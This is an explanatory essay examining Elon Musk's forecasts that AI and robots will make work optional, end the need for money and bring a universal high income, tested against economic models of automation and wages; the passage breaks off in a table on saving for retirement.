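# Elon Musk's prediction that AI will make work optional

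## What Musk predicts, and the terms needed to judge it

Elon Musk, the chief executive of the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, predicts that artificial intelligence and robots will make work optional within 10 to 20 years. People who like working would carry on, but nobody would have to. Musk also expects money to stop mattering at some point and everyone to receive what he calls a "universal high income". He still held this view in September 2026, when he said at the White House that AI and robots would most likely bring an age of abundance and a universal high income (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*).

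Headlines tend to run these statements together as one prediction. They are three, and they differ in how definite they are.

### Work, money and income

Only the claim about work has a date. Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades* quotes Musk's November 2025 prediction that "work will be optional" in the long term, which he put at "maybe it's 10, 20 years or something like that". That gives a window from late 2035 to late 2045. Musk would still be right if plenty of people had jobs in 2045, as long as they could live well without them.

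Saudi Arabia's communications ministry (MCIT), whose minister chaired the session at which Musk spoke, published a weaker version of his prediction. MCIT's *Elon Musk and Jensen Huang Announce Supercomputing Projects and Advanced Technologies* (2025) describes him as suggesting that technology could make many jobs optional. That version would be true if machines took over half of all occupations, but Musk's would still be false because people in the other half would have to work.

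Musk gave no date for his prediction that money will become irrelevant. He called it a guess, made it depend on continued improvement in AI and robotics, and placed it "at some point in the future". He also made an exception for electricity and physical matter, which he expects to remain limited. Fortune's headline applies the 10 to 20 years to both optional work and irrelevant money, but Musk applied that figure only to work.

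Musk's vaguest claim is about income. He used the phrase "universal high income" at Viva Technology, a trade conference, in 2024, without explaining how such a system would work. In April 2026 he said the federal government would pay it, but he has never named a sum. He usually speaks of it as something that will happen, not as a policy somebody must enact. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, an article for the Basic Income Earth Network, quotes him as saying "There will be universal high income." The same article quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, but Amodei's claim is conditional. He says that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, long-term income support will probably be necessary, and taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for it.

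The last two claims seem to conflict, because an income is ordinarily a sum of money, and a high income would be worth little once money became irrelevant. They are consistent if the payments come first and money becomes irrelevant later, or if "income" loosely means a generous supply of goods.

### Musk and Cuban

Musk runs companies that are trying to build the machines that would make work optional. Tesla is developing Optimus, a humanoid robot meant to do general physical work, and Musk wants it to eventually account for 80% of Tesla's value. In its report on the second quarter of 2026, Tesla told investors that it had shut down the production lines for two of its car models in Fremont, California, and had begun building an Optimus factory there. Customers do not have the robot yet. Musk now aims to make the first deliveries in late 2027, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries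 to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026).

The software side is part of SpaceX. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Musk as the company's founder, chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. (A Form S-1, or prospectus, is the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public.) SpaceX acquired Musk's AI company, xAI, effective 2 February 2026. The acquisition included the chatbot Grok and the social network X, as Condon and O'Brien (2026) reported at the time in *'Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale'*.

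Musk's robot and AI businesses may yet end up in one company. He has called a merger of Tesla and SpaceX "a good idea", and special committees at both companies are working on the terms. The combined company would be worth about $3.5 trillion, according to *Tesla shareholders set to meet as SpaceX merger talks loom* (Sriram and Roy, 2026). The two companies had not agreed on a merger as of 4 December, according to *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (Reuters, 2026).

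In March 2026 the investor Mark Cuban replied to Musk on X with a parody of the risk disclosures that companies must give before a share offering. JBizNews' *Mark Cuban Fires Back At Musk's 'Work Optional' Vision* describes the reply. Cuban was an investor on *Shark Tank*, the American programme on which entrepreneurs pitch for funding, from 2012 to 2025, and he used to be the principal owner of the Dallas Mavericks basketball team.

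### When Musk said it

Musk made the best-known version of the prediction on 19 November 2025, at the US-Saudi Investment Forum in the Kennedy Center in Washington. He was on a panel with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The date is well established, because Shimabukuro (2025) posted a rough transcript that afternoon, and the Saudi ministry's summary and an Associated Press report by Boak (2025) followed the next day.

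Even so, people often date the prediction to January 2026, two months late, because Fortune published its story twice. It first ran the story on 20 November 2025, then published a version of it again on 19 January 2026 as Rogelberg (2026), *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional*. The page now shows the January date at the top and notes the earlier publication only in a line at the foot. The text mentions a podcast from "earlier this month", meaning January, but the photo caption still places the forum "this week". The text also calls the 2024 Viva Technology event "last year's conference", which was correct in November but not in January.

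The two months matter to the order of events, though they hardly affect a forecast with a ten-year window. When Musk spoke at the forum, xAI was still a separate company, and Cuban would not reply for another four months.

Musk made the prediction again in 2026. The post that Cuban answered in March reads "Working will be optional in the future." In July, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Backs Chamath's Bold AI Thesis* (2026) reported his support for a similar forecast by the investor Chamath Palihapitiya. Other quotations have no date. For example, Knight's article of July 2026 quotes Musk as saying that working will be optional in "less than 20 years", perhaps in as few as 10 or 15, but does not say when he said it.

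### What "optional" requires

A job produces a good or service, and it provides the worker with a wage to buy what other people produce. There is usually no reason to distinguish these two functions, since they happen together. Automation separates them, because a machine can do the work without anyone earning a wage for it. Nearly every dispute about Musk's prediction concerns this separation.

Work is optional in Musk's sense only when it is unnecessary for both production and income. It is unnecessary for production when machines can do everything that people want done, and unnecessary for income when people can pay their living expenses without a wage.

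A hypothetical couple with one child rents a flat. One of them drives a delivery van and the other keeps the books for a small firm. Together they earn $80,000 a year and spend all of it, and they own no shares or property. If robots could drive, build, harvest and repair, and software could keep books, all for less than a person costs, both employers might replace them. The economy as a whole might well produce more than before without the couple's work, but they would have no income to buy any of what it produced. It would be strange to call work optional for them, because they would need paid work as much as before and nobody would hire them.

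A little arithmetic shows what would have to change. A household's income has three parts:

income = wages + returns on what it owns + payments from the state or anyone else

For this family the sum was 80,000 + 0 + 0, and it is now 0 + 0 + 0. Work is optional for them when the second and third parts alone cover the cost of the life they want. They could get there by owning part of the robot companies and living on the dividends, or by receiving payments from the state. The cost of living could also fall, which is what people usually mean when they say that AI will bring abundance.

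Falling costs would greatly reduce the income the family needs, but would not provide it. If machines made everything 90% cheaper, the family could live as before on $8,000 a year. A modest payment or a small shareholding could cover that, but with no income at all the family still could not afford it. They would need such a claim until everything they need was free.

Seen this way, Musk's three claims form one argument. His claim about work, so far as it rests on what robots can do, is about production. The universal high income would supply the third part of the sum, and the end of money, if it came, would make the sum unnecessary. Without those two claims, only a forecast about machines remains, and we can't yet conclude from it whether the couple can pay the rent.

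Buying a robot does not change this. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Claims Money Won't Exist in the Future* compares the idea to imagining that home appliances pay for themselves. A household robot that cooks and cleans saves its owner time and some money, as a washing machine does. It provides income for rent only if someone outside the household pays for its labour, in which case it is like any other property that earns a return.

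Work can also be optional for some people while the economy still depends on human labour for nearly everything. A retired teacher with a good pension does not have to work, and neither does an heir. But work could not be optional for everyone in this way, because the pension buys things that other people work to make. If a government sent each household $80,000 tomorrow and everyone resigned, there would be very little to buy. An income scheme without robots would therefore not deliver what Musk describes.

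Musk compares optional work to growing vegetables at home even though the shop sells them. This illustrates work as a hobby well, but the person in the example already has the money to buy the vegetables.

### Four terms

*Universal basic income* (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every person, usually enough for basic needs. It has no conditions, so people keep it if they find a job, whereas unemployment benefit normally stops. Sam Altman of OpenAI has been a prominent advocate among the heads of AI companies.

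*Universal high income* (UHI) is Musk's term for a payment to everyone that supports a high standard of living. It differs from UBI in how much it pays. If a UBI paid each adult $12,000 a year, the couple above would receive $24,000, which at today's prices is $56,000 less than they would need to maintain their old standard of living. They would not starve, but they would look for work. A UHI would have to pay them at least $80,000, or prices would have to fall until a smaller sum bought as much.

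*Post-scarcity* is a state in which goods and services are so plentiful that they need not be rationed by price, as breathable air already is in most places. The term comes up in connection with Musk because he recommends Iain M. Banks's Culture novels as a picture of how AI might turn out well. These science fiction novels are set in a society with superintelligent machines, no conventional jobs and no money. Musk's own forecast goes a little less far than this because he makes an exception for electricity and matter.

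The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay rather than to the owners of capital (machines, buildings, land and companies). If a country's income is $100, and workers receive $60 and owners $40, the labour share is 60%. If machines then doubled the country's income to $200 while total pay fell to $20, average income would double but the labour share would drop to 10%. Owners would receive $180, more than four times what they had before, while families that live on wages alone would have on average a third of their former income. If machines did all the work, the labour share would be close to zero, and what each household could buy would depend entirely on what it owned and what it received from others.

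## 2016 to November 2025: from basic income to optional work

Musk had been predicting mass automation for nine years when he spoke in Washington. His economic reasoning had hardly changed, but the income he promised had grown, and he had eventually given a rough date for when work would become optional.

### Basic income, 2016 and 2017

On 4 November 2016 Musk told CNBC that automation had a "pretty good chance" of leading to a universal basic income or something similar. He said he was not sure what else one would do, as Morris reported in *Elon Musk Thinks Automation Will Lead to a Universal Basic Income* (2016).

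Musk was firmer at the World Government Summit in Dubai on 13 February 2017 (date from Business Insider's *Elon Musk doubles down on universal basic income*). He said a basic income was now "going to be necessary", according to the Basic Income Earth Network, which reprinted his answer in full (BIEN, 2017). He predicted that there would be fewer and fewer jobs that a robot could not do better, that output would be extremely high, and that "almost everything will get very cheap". "These are not things I wish will happen," he said, but he thought them probable.

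By 2017, Musk had already made his full argument about abundance. In it, a basic income would help people who could no longer find work.

### "High" replaces "basic", 2023 and 2024

On 2 November 2023, after the AI Safety Summit in Britain, Musk talked on stage in London with Rishi Sunak, then the prime minister. "There will come a point where no job is needed," he said, just after cautioning that "it's hard to say exactly what that moment is". He said anyone who wanted a job for personal satisfaction could still have one. Both quotes are in a recording with a transcript on Dailymotion.

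In the same conversation, he told Sunak, "We won't have universal basic income, we'll have universal high income," according to Taylor (2023), in *Elon Musk says AI will create a future where 'no job is needed'*. He reasoned that everyone would have access to the technology, which he called an equalizer. Access alone, however, would not give anyone an income.

Musk told the Viva Technology conference in Paris by video link on 23 May 2024 that "probably none of us will have a job." He predicted that people would work as a hobby, while AI and robots supplied any goods and services they wanted. Slashdot's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Eliminate Our Need to Work at Jobs* (2024) takes his remarks from CNN. CNN also cited researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had reported in January 2024 that employers would not yet save money by automating most of the jobs considered vulnerable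 to AI.

### A date, November 2025

Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan in the autumn of 2025 that there would be a universal high income "in a benign scenario". He expected desk jobs to disappear first and physical jobs such as plumbing to last much longer, with "a lot of trauma and disruption along the way". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Said Work Will Be 'Optional' In The Coming Years* dates the interview to October in one paragraph and to 7 November in another. October is more likely because the article embeds posts from 1 November that repeat what he said.

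At the US-Saudi forum on 19 November, Musk was asked about the long-term effects of AI and robots on the workforce. Fox Business reported that his answer began "I don't know what long term is", which many headlines left out. He then guessed that "long term" might mean 10 to 20 years, but shared no calculation behind that figure.

He then compared work to playing sports or a video game, and to growing vegetables in the backyard. "Some people still do it because they like growing vegetables," Rogelberg quotes him as saying. Jensen Huang, who was on the panel with him, made a safer prediction, one that would be true even if everybody still had to work. "Everybody's jobs will be different," Huang said, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang and Elon Musk Say AI Will Rewrite Work* (2025).

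Over the nine years, Musk went from describing the loss of jobs as a problem that needed a remedy to describing work as a choice about how to spend the day. He gave no new economic reason for the change, so the economic analysis of his claim has to come from elsewhere. Economists have studied the question in some detail.

### How the cost of a machine limits a wage

Once a machine can do a task, its hourly cost limits what people can earn at that task, because employers have no reason to pay a person much more than the machine costs.

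A hypothetical robot costs $30,000 and works 5,000 hours a year for five years, or 25,000 hours in all. Its purchase price comes to $1.20 an hour, and power and upkeep add $1, for a total of $2.20 an hour.

Suppose the van driver in the couple described earlier earned half of their $80,000, or $20 an hour over a 2,000-hour year. If the robot can do the whole job equally well, the driver can keep the job only by accepting about $2.20 an hour, or $4,400 a year. Even a robot that cost $100,000 and worked at half the driver's speed would do an hour's worth of the driver's work for $10, half the old wage.

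The ceiling applies only if robots can do the entire task, including the stairs and the broken doorbell, and there are enough of them. While robots are scarce, their owners can rent them out for nearly $20 an hour and the driver's pay hardly moves. That pay falls as factories make more robots. The driver could switch to work that no robot can do, but so could every other driver, and the extra applicants would push down pay there too.

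The driver's standard of living also depends on prices. If robots made everything 90% cheaper, $4,400 would buy what $44,000 buys now, and the driver would be slightly better off than before. But if rents stayed where they were, the driver could not afford a flat. We therefore need a model of the whole economy, not just of money wages, to tell whether workers would end up poorer.

### Korinek and Suh: output rises and wages collapse

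Korinek and Suh (2024) built such a model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can perform every task humans can. They split all work into very small tasks and rank these by how much computation a machine needs for each. Walking over uneven ground, for example, takes far more computation than adding up a spreadsheet. Machines can do every task below a certain level, which rises every year, and only people can do the rest.

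Wages then depend on a race. Automation pushes people out of tasks, which lowers pay. Investment adds machines, and these make the remaining human tasks more valuable, because production needs all the tasks together. If machines can eventually do everything, people lose the race for certain, and the economy's output becomes

output = A × (capital + labour)

where A is a measure of productivity. A worker is now interchangeable with a unit of capital and earns the same as one.

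Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units of capital per worker, machines that can do 61% of tasks, and A equal to 0.5. Under their equations, output per worker is about 2.14 and the wage is about 1.40. If machines became able to do every task overnight, with no new capital, output per worker would rise 31% to 0.5 × 5.6 = 2.80, while the wage would fall 64% to 0.50. The owners of capital would receive both the added output and the lost wages, and their return per unit would roughly triple.

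Wages would reach that floor well before machines could do everything. With the same amount of capital, wages would reach it once machines could do about 82% of tasks, because displaced workers would be competing to do the other 18%.

Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios, this time letting investment respond:

| Scenario | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Output grows about 2% a year and wages rise roughly with it |
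| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Wages rise a little, then collapse before year 20; output ends up growing 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Korinek and Suh took the 5-year and 20-year figures from an estimate that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023, not from their model. The 20-year scenario is close to the far end of Musk's window, and in it anyone who lives on wages alone is in serious trouble just as economic growth accelerates.

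The scenarios differ mainly in how many hard tasks are left. If human work has no upper limit on its difficulty and there are plenty of hard tasks, wages can rise forever. Korinek and Suh think a limit is plausible because the brain's computing capacity is finite.

Two extensions of Korinek and Suh's model have opposite effects on wages. If AI also automates research, productivity rises quickly and wages can recover after the collapse. If production depends on a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, the outlook for wages gets worse. When a fixed resource takes 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years. Musk's exception for electricity and matter points to this kind of limit. Korinek and Suh did not combine the two extensions, so their model doesn't show which effect would be larger.

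In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek concluded that society could give "a small sliver" of its fast-growing output to workers whose labour had lost its value. On the starting values above, raising a worker's income from 0.50 back to 1.40 would at first take 0.90 out of 2.80, about a third of output. After 12 years of 18% annual growth, it would take only about 4%. This would only restore the old wage, which is less than Musk promises.

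### Restrepo: wages hold up but stop mattering

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, is less gloomy about wages. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, dated 22 October, four weeks before the forum, assumes that computers can do every kind of work at some finite cost in computing power, or "compute". He also assumes that compute keeps growing without limit, and that competitive markets pay people and computers what each adds to output. (He discloses that he has sat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic since May 2025.)

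He calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, unless its price rises without limit. His examples include food and energy production, logistics and science. Work is "supplementary" if the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it, which may be true of crafts, hospitality and customer support.

In this model, all bottleneck work is eventually automated. If people kept one essential task while computers expanded everything else, that task would become more valuable until automating it was worth the compute. People may keep some supplementary work, but only because they do it so cheaply that the compute is better used elsewhere.

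In the long run, a person's wage cannot exceed the value of the compute needed to replace them. This is the $2.20 ceiling applied to the whole economy. Because compute is never free, the wage stays above zero, but the wage stops growing while output keeps growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

The theorem includes no timeline. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and he puts a human brain at 10¹⁵ or more. Eight billion brains would then perform at least 8 × 10²⁴, or 8,000 times as many as all those computers. Compute grew after 2023, but by this crude measure it was still far below the brains' total. Restrepo also cites a possible long-run figure of 10⁵⁴ for compute, which would make the brains' total negligible by comparison.

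Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they would earn what they used to earn. If workers earned less than that in the AI economy, moving them into the zone would raise total output, and in a competitive market they would already have moved.

Restrepo's result differs from Korinek and Suh's because the two models make different assumptions about what production needs. Restrepo assumes that workers need only their own skills, while Korinek and Suh assume that they also need capital. In Korinek and Suh's model, capital earns about three times as much once AI can use it for everything, so workers who wanted to produce as they did before AI would have to pay about three times as much for their tools. Restrepo concedes that his proof fails if production depends on other scarce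 resources, though he expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy as well. Whether wages collapse therefore depends largely on whether demand from the AI economy would price workers out of equipment, land and power.

Even under his assumptions, some workers lose pay. If the pace of progress in AI software limits automation, pay changes in jumps, and when a machine takes over workers' last unautomated task, their pay drops suddenly.

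The economist Restrepo ends by observing that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, whereas in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". Musk makes the same claim about production. Restrepo adds that nearly all income would go to the owners of compute, so people would need a share of it through a universal income or public ownership.

### Would people still pay for people?

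Some economists doubt that human work would lose its value in this way. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) responds directly to Restrepo, arguing that people would be missed because somebody has to decide what the machines should do, check the results and accept liability when things go wrong. It argues that the cost of human checking holds back growth more than the cost of automation does.

Restrepo's assumptions rule this out, since they treat checking as one more kind of work that computers can do at some price. That may well be reasonable for checking itself, as machines already check a good deal of other machines' work. Liability is harder to hand over because it depends on the law as well as on ability, and a legislature can require a human signature indefinitely.

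People may also want some things specifically from other people. Restrepo replies that in therapy and medicine, enough compute can make up for the missing human touch. He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it was not human, and probably few would. His argument is weaker where customers are paying to see a particular person, as at a live concert, and he accepts that humans could keep doing such work.

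Fortune (2026) reported that he thinks most human work won't be automated, but he only calls it possible that "much of today's work" never will be. That would be little comfort to the workers, who would keep their jobs because their pay was too low to make replacing them worthwhile.

Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for humans even though machines could do it, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers. If society reserves enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing after full automation becomes possible. But in a simulation where a government begins to hold automation back in year 14 to protect wages, the economy eventually loses almost all the output it could have had. Society might also stop reserving these jobs, because it would be hard to defend using human judges once AI judges were clearly fairer, or to prefer human priests once nobody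 could tell them from machines.

If people keep wanting human musicians, nurses and priests, that demand would support wages but would not make work optional, as Musk predicts. Customers would need a source of income, and some people would still have to work, including on night shifts.

### Marinescu and Kording: cheap software, expensive machines

Restrepo's model treats mental and physical work alike. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes only that assumption. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as seeing and walking, are hard for machines. If physical tasks are expensive enough to automate relative to mental ones, people keep doing some of them, and the labour share stays above zero even with unlimited compute. But the paper doesn't estimate the difference in cost.

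*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), a Brookings Institution working paper by the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu, a labour economist at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates that the price of a given AI task halves about every six months. Rogelberg quotes a price that fell at exactly this rate, from $10 for a million tokens (the small units of text in which AI use is billed) in April 2024 to $2.50 a year later. The price of the average industrial robot fell much more slowly, from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, halving about every 13 years. At those rates, in a decade the price of an AI task would fall to about a millionth of its starting level, and the price of a robot would fall by about 40%.

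The robot figures come from a 2021 report by the investment firm ARK, so the price for 2025 was a forecast. At $20,000, the robot in the example above would cost $1.80 an hour, far less than almost any American worker, which suggests that price is not the main obstacle. Robots have not replaced those workers because an industrial robot usually does one job in a place built around it. Marinescu herself told Rogelberg that physical machines are highly specialised.

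Kording and Marinescu's second point is that returns to intelligence diminish, because intelligence needs physical means to affect the world. They call this "intelligence saturation". If a delivery firm with ten vans wastes 30% of its driving on poor routes, for example, perfect planning software would let the same vans make 43% more deliveries. Software a thousand times more intelligent would not increase deliveries any further, so the firm would have to buy an eleventh van to make more.

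Their model therefore has an intelligence sector, for work that can be done remotely, and a physical sector. As AI takes over intelligence work, workers crowd into the physical sector. In the baseline simulation, wages rise at first because AI makes the economy more productive, then fall as the crowding gets worse. Marinescu estimates that wage growth may slow once AI has automated about a third of cognitive tasks, according to Penn SP2's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says*.

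That estimate warrants some caution because Kording and Marinescu say they chose two of the model's weights to illustrate a rise followed by a fall, so the shape of the curve is partly assumed. When they give the physical sector a weight of 0.35 instead of 0.20, wages rise until intelligence tasks are fully automated. Wages also rise throughout if the stock of AI doubles every six months, and later level off. The evidence for saturation is suggestive at best. In a 2024 survey, for example, generative AI saved American workers as a whole only 1.4% of their time, but that was before AI agents could carry out long tasks on their own.

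The objection also depends on robots remaining clumsy. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that progress in robotics could make physical labour far easier to replace. If better AI turned a cheap machine into a general-purpose worker, hardware would limit automation less, though somebody would still have to build the machines.

Marinescu agrees with Musk that work is heading toward full-scale automation, but she doubts that it will take only 10 to 20 years. She told Rogelberg that people have been building machines at scale since the industrial revolution, and that progress gets harder in a technology that old. She also thought that employers were adopting AI more slowly than expected. Musk had also told Rogan that plumbers' jobs would last longer than office workers' jobs, so he and Marinescu disagree mostly about how long physical jobs such as plumbing will last.

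## December 2025 to February 2026: the advice not to save, and an end to money

In December 2025, a few weeks after the Washington forum, Musk concluded from his prediction that people don't need to save. The investor Ray Dalio had just announced a donation to "Trump accounts", the savings and investment accounts that a 2025 law created for American children. Michael and Susan Dell had donated before him. Musk replied on X that the Dells had made a nice gesture, but that there would be "no poverty in the future and so no need to save money", according to Fox Business' *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'*.

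In January he applied this to pensions. "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement," he said on *Moonshots*, a podcast that Peter Diamandis and Dave Blundin released on 6 January 2026. In 10 or 20 years, he added, "it won't matter". The Singju Post (2026) transcribes these as two sentences. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, joins them, which makes the advice seem to apply only to people who will retire in 10 or 20 years, whereas in the transcript it also applies to a 25-year-old. The article is dated 26 April, but Fortune first published a version of it on 12 January, so Musk did not repeat the advice in the spring.

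Musk said saving would be irrelevant "if any of the things that we've said are true", but that condition is much too weak. Earlier in the podcast he had said that AI could already do half or more of all white-collar jobs. If that were the only claim that proved true, office workers would need savings more than ever. He had also predicted social unrest and a bumpy transition. A family that expects to lose its wages some years before a universal high income arrives needs savings to live on until then.

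Diamandis asked where people would get the money to buy what the machines produced, and whether governments would tax companies to provide it. Instead of answering, Musk advised people not to save for retirement, which he called a "side recommendation." A few minutes earlier he had said, "it's not like I got this all figured out."

Musk did not repeat the advice not to save at Davos on 22 January, where Larry Fink, the head of the asset manager BlackRock, interviewed him. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Musk predicts abundance and more robots than people, but does not mention retirement or the end of money. Fink opened by saying that more citizens should invest, and pointed to Tesla's compound return of 43% since it went public, for which Musk credited his team. When Fink asked him to look 10 or 20 years ahead, Musk said, "I don't know what's going to happen in 10 years."

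### Why Musk expects money to disappear

Musk gave his fullest explanation to the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath, in a podcast episode released on 30 November 2025. The undated remark that work will be optional in "less than 20 years" comes from the same conversation. According to The Singju Post's transcript (2025), Musk described money as "an information system for labor allocation". He said that someone stranded on a desert island with a trillion dollars could buy nothing, because nobody else would be there to work. If robots and AI can meet all human needs, he reasoned, there will be no human labour to allocate, and "money disappears as a concept".

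A lone castaway on the island has no one to hire, but also no one to compete with for the beach or the water. If a second castaway washed up and the only spring filled one barrel a day, the two would have to settle who drank what, even if neither ever worked for the other. Musk's future has plenty of robot labour, but its eight billion people may still want the same scarce resources.

His other argument is that people will run out of things to want. In March 2026 he guessed that an economy a thousand times the size of today's would probably satisfy every desire people could think of. This is a better argument than the one about labour, because it covers everything money buys, whether people or machines made it. But the argument works only if machines can produce more of everything people want.

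Musk's model for this future is the moneyless society in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which he told Kamath were the best imagining of it he had read. Banks called himself a socialist (Rogelberg 2026, *Despite his new trillionaire status*). The novels give a good idea of what living in such a society might be like, but they aren't evidence that anyone can build one. Some things are scarce even in the Culture. In *Look to Windward* (2000), anyone can watch the broadcast of a new symphony, but seats at the performance are limited, and people barter favours to get them.

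### From dollars to watts

Musk usually predicts that energy, sometimes along with mass, will replace money. He told Kamath that energy is "the true currency", and told Diamandis in January that the currency of the future "will essentially just be wattage". In a later conversation with Diamandis, he said that AI would not use human currency and would care only about power and mass, or "wattage and tonnage". In June he wrote that "mass and energy will take the place of dollars", as Business Today (2026) reported.

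Wallstreetcn's *Elon Musk's latest interview* (2026) quoted the "wattage and tonnage" conversation on 12 March and dated the event to 11 March. The full exchange is in Moonshots with Peter Diamandis' *Elon Musk* (2026), an episode released on 17 March. The conversation is easy to misdate because Diamandis posted a clip of it on 11 June, and Rogelberg's article the next day called it recent.

Musk told Kamath that machines would "decouple from the monetary system" once robots mine the materials for chips and solar panels and use them to make more robots. They would then no longer need to buy anything from people. Something similar happens inside a car company, where doors go from the paint shop to the assembly line without anyone selling them. But if two robot industries wanted the same lithium deposit, they would need a way to decide which got it. Musk's idea also doesn't explain how a person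 outside this loop would get a flat.

When Musk recommended the Culture novels in November, he placed their moneyless society in the "far future". By July 2026 he expected the change within ten years, saying "Money won't matter in 2036" in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). When the interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, doubted that his shareholders thought so, he conceded, "I guess between now and then you'll need money, sure." The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, who also expects great abundance, replied that money would stop mattering "only if the politics permits" it, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*.

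### What money does

People use money to measure what things are worth, store value for later, and decide who gets what. For Musk's prediction to come true, people would have to stop needing each of these functions or find another way to perform it.

Energy would be a poor measure of value. Two identical flats, one facing the sea and the other a motorway, take the same number of kilowatt-hours to build. If each were priced at that number, nearly everyone would choose the sea view. The price of that flat would have to rise until only one household still wanted it, and the kilowatt-hour would then be used as money, just as the dollar is.

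Kamath pointed out that energy could not store value if solar power became free and abundant. Musk replied that "you can't really store wealth" and that people only accumulate numbers in a database, which they can use to get other people to do things. He has a point, because a pension fund does not contain the meals a retired person will eat, and somebody has to cook them at the time. But people can also save by buying part of a machine. If robots did the cooking, shares in the robot company would pay for the meals. In the example from Korinek and Suh's model, the return on capital roughly tripled once machines could do every task, so people who had invested their savings would gain from the automation that is supposed to make saving pointless.

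Even cash savings might do unusually well in the years before money disappeared. Musk's best guess on the January podcast was that a universal high income would come through falling prices. If prices fell by 90%, $10,000 in the bank would buy what $100,000 buys now.

### What would still be scarce

Deciding who gets what is the hardest of the three to do without. Royle (2025) asks in *Bad luck, six-figure earners* who would get "the larger home in the better location" if there were no money. Robots could build as many homes as people wanted, and build them taller, but they could not fit them all within a ten-minute walk of the same beach.

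Musk himself says that energy and computing power are scarce now. At Davos he said that electricity was the limiting factor for AI, and that the industry might soon make more chips than it could turn on. In July he expected data centres in space to solve the power problem, after which chips would be the constraint again.

He also put average American power use at 500 gigawatts, which is about 1.5 kilowatts for each of roughly 340 million people, or 35 kilowatt-hours a day. If the government gave everyone this amount free, a woman who wanted a hundred AI agents to design her a cathedral might use up her share early in the day, while her neighbour, away hiking, used almost none. Kilowatt-hours would become money if the two could trade them; otherwise she would go without and his share might go to waste.

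Generating more power would help, but demand for computing, unlike demand for food, has no obvious limit. Musk expects AI to keep doing things for itself after it has given people everything they want. People would then be competing with machines for electricity and materials.

Michael Saylor, the founder of the software firm Strategy, objected in August 2026 that status will always be scarce, because not everyone can be above average. He agrees that necessities may become very cheap or free, but expects people to spend their money on whatever remains exclusive. "Everybody gets a car, but how many people get a Porsche?" he asked (Fore, 2026, *Elon Musk says AI will make money disappear*). Robots could presumably make a Porsche for everyone, but then owning one would impress nobody, and people would compete for something else. Saylor has an interest in the matter, because his company has built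 its business around Bitcoin, whose appeal depends on its scarcity. But Kamath had also asked Musk what people would compete for once everyone had enough, and Musk said he was "not exactly sure".

Other people's time is also limited. A robot may become a better nurse or piano teacher than any human, but it cannot give a particular singer more evenings to perform.

None of this proves that money will survive, because there are other ways to ration. If 10,000 households want 100 beach houses, a government could hold a lottery, keep a waiting list, or let an official or an AI decide. Societies already refuse, for good reasons, to sell some scarce things, such as organs for transplant. But each method has problems. A lottery gives some houses to people who don't much like the sea and will want to swap. A queue works badly if nobody has a job, because everybody has time to wait. When an official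 decides, people compete for the official's favour. Prices favour the rich, which is a serious fault, but they let someone sell a beach house and buy something they would rather have, without first finding a person who has that thing and wants a beach house.

### Money could matter less without disappearing

Musk could reasonably reply that money might lose most of its importance without vanishing. He came close to saying this when he told Kamath that money's "relevance declines dramatically" and that he was "not sure we will have it". Similarly, most households in rich countries pay for tap water, but few people choose a career to afford it.

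Suppose the couple described earlier still had $80,000 a year and spent $24,000 on rent and $56,000 on everything else. If everything else became 95% cheaper, it would cost them $2,800. They could then live as before on $26,800, about 90% of it rent, so they would hardly think about money when shopping but would still have to when moving house.

Rent might fall too. Musk told Kamath that people would no longer have to live in a city for their job, so some would leave, and land in expensive centres would become less sought-after. But rent could also rise. If the couple's neighbours had as much money left over, they could all offer up to $77,200 a year for the best flats, and bid up the rent until much of the saving went to landlords. Which effect would be larger depends on how many people live in cities for work and how many live there because they like it.

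This milder prediction is believable, at least if the robots arrive. But it does not support the advice to stop saving, because people would still need money for the things that stayed expensive, and a home is many people's largest expense.

### Saving as a bet

A worker who saves $500 a month for 30 years, at a return of 5% a year after inflation, ends up with

500 × ((1 + 0.05/12)³⁶⁰ − 1) ÷ (0.05/12) ≈ $416,000

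The worker paid in $180,000 of this, and the rest is growth. The table compares this worker with one who takes Musk's advice. It assumes that if Musk is right, money stops mattering after 20 years, the longest time in his range.

| | Musk is right | Musk is wrong |
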